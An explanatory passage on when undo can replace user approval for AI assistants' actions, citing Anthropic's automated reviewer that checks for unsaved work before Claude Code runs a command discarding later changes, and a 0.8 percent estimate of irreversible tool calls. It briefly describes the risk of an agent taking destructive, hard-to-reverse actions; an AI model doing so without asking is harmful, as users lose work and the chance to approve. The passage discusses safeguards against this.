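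A change to a file can also become hard to reverse. If a colleague has copied a wrong figure from a shared budget into an invoice, restoring the budget won't correct the invoice. Restoring an old version may delete good changes made since then. Programmers face this risk with a command that returns a project to its last saved version and discards any later work. Anthropic now has its automated reviewer check for unsaved work before Claude Code runs such a command. An assistant that offers undo should also check for work that would be lost, and if possible reverse only its own change.

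Undo is a good replacement for approval when the change stays within the user's workspace, the assistant keeps the previous version, and the user will see the change before anyone relies on it. The assistant still needs to ask before sending messages, making non-refundable purchases or deleting the only copy of something.

These exceptions may be rare enough that the user has little to approve. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. Almost half the calls were for software work, where old versions are usually available, so an assistant that sends messages and buys things would probably take irreversible actions more often. But even on the Charlotte trip, the traveller might need to approve only the non-refundable ticket and the email to the client. She could cancel a refundable hotel room or delete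 a calendar entry later, as long as the assistant told her about them.
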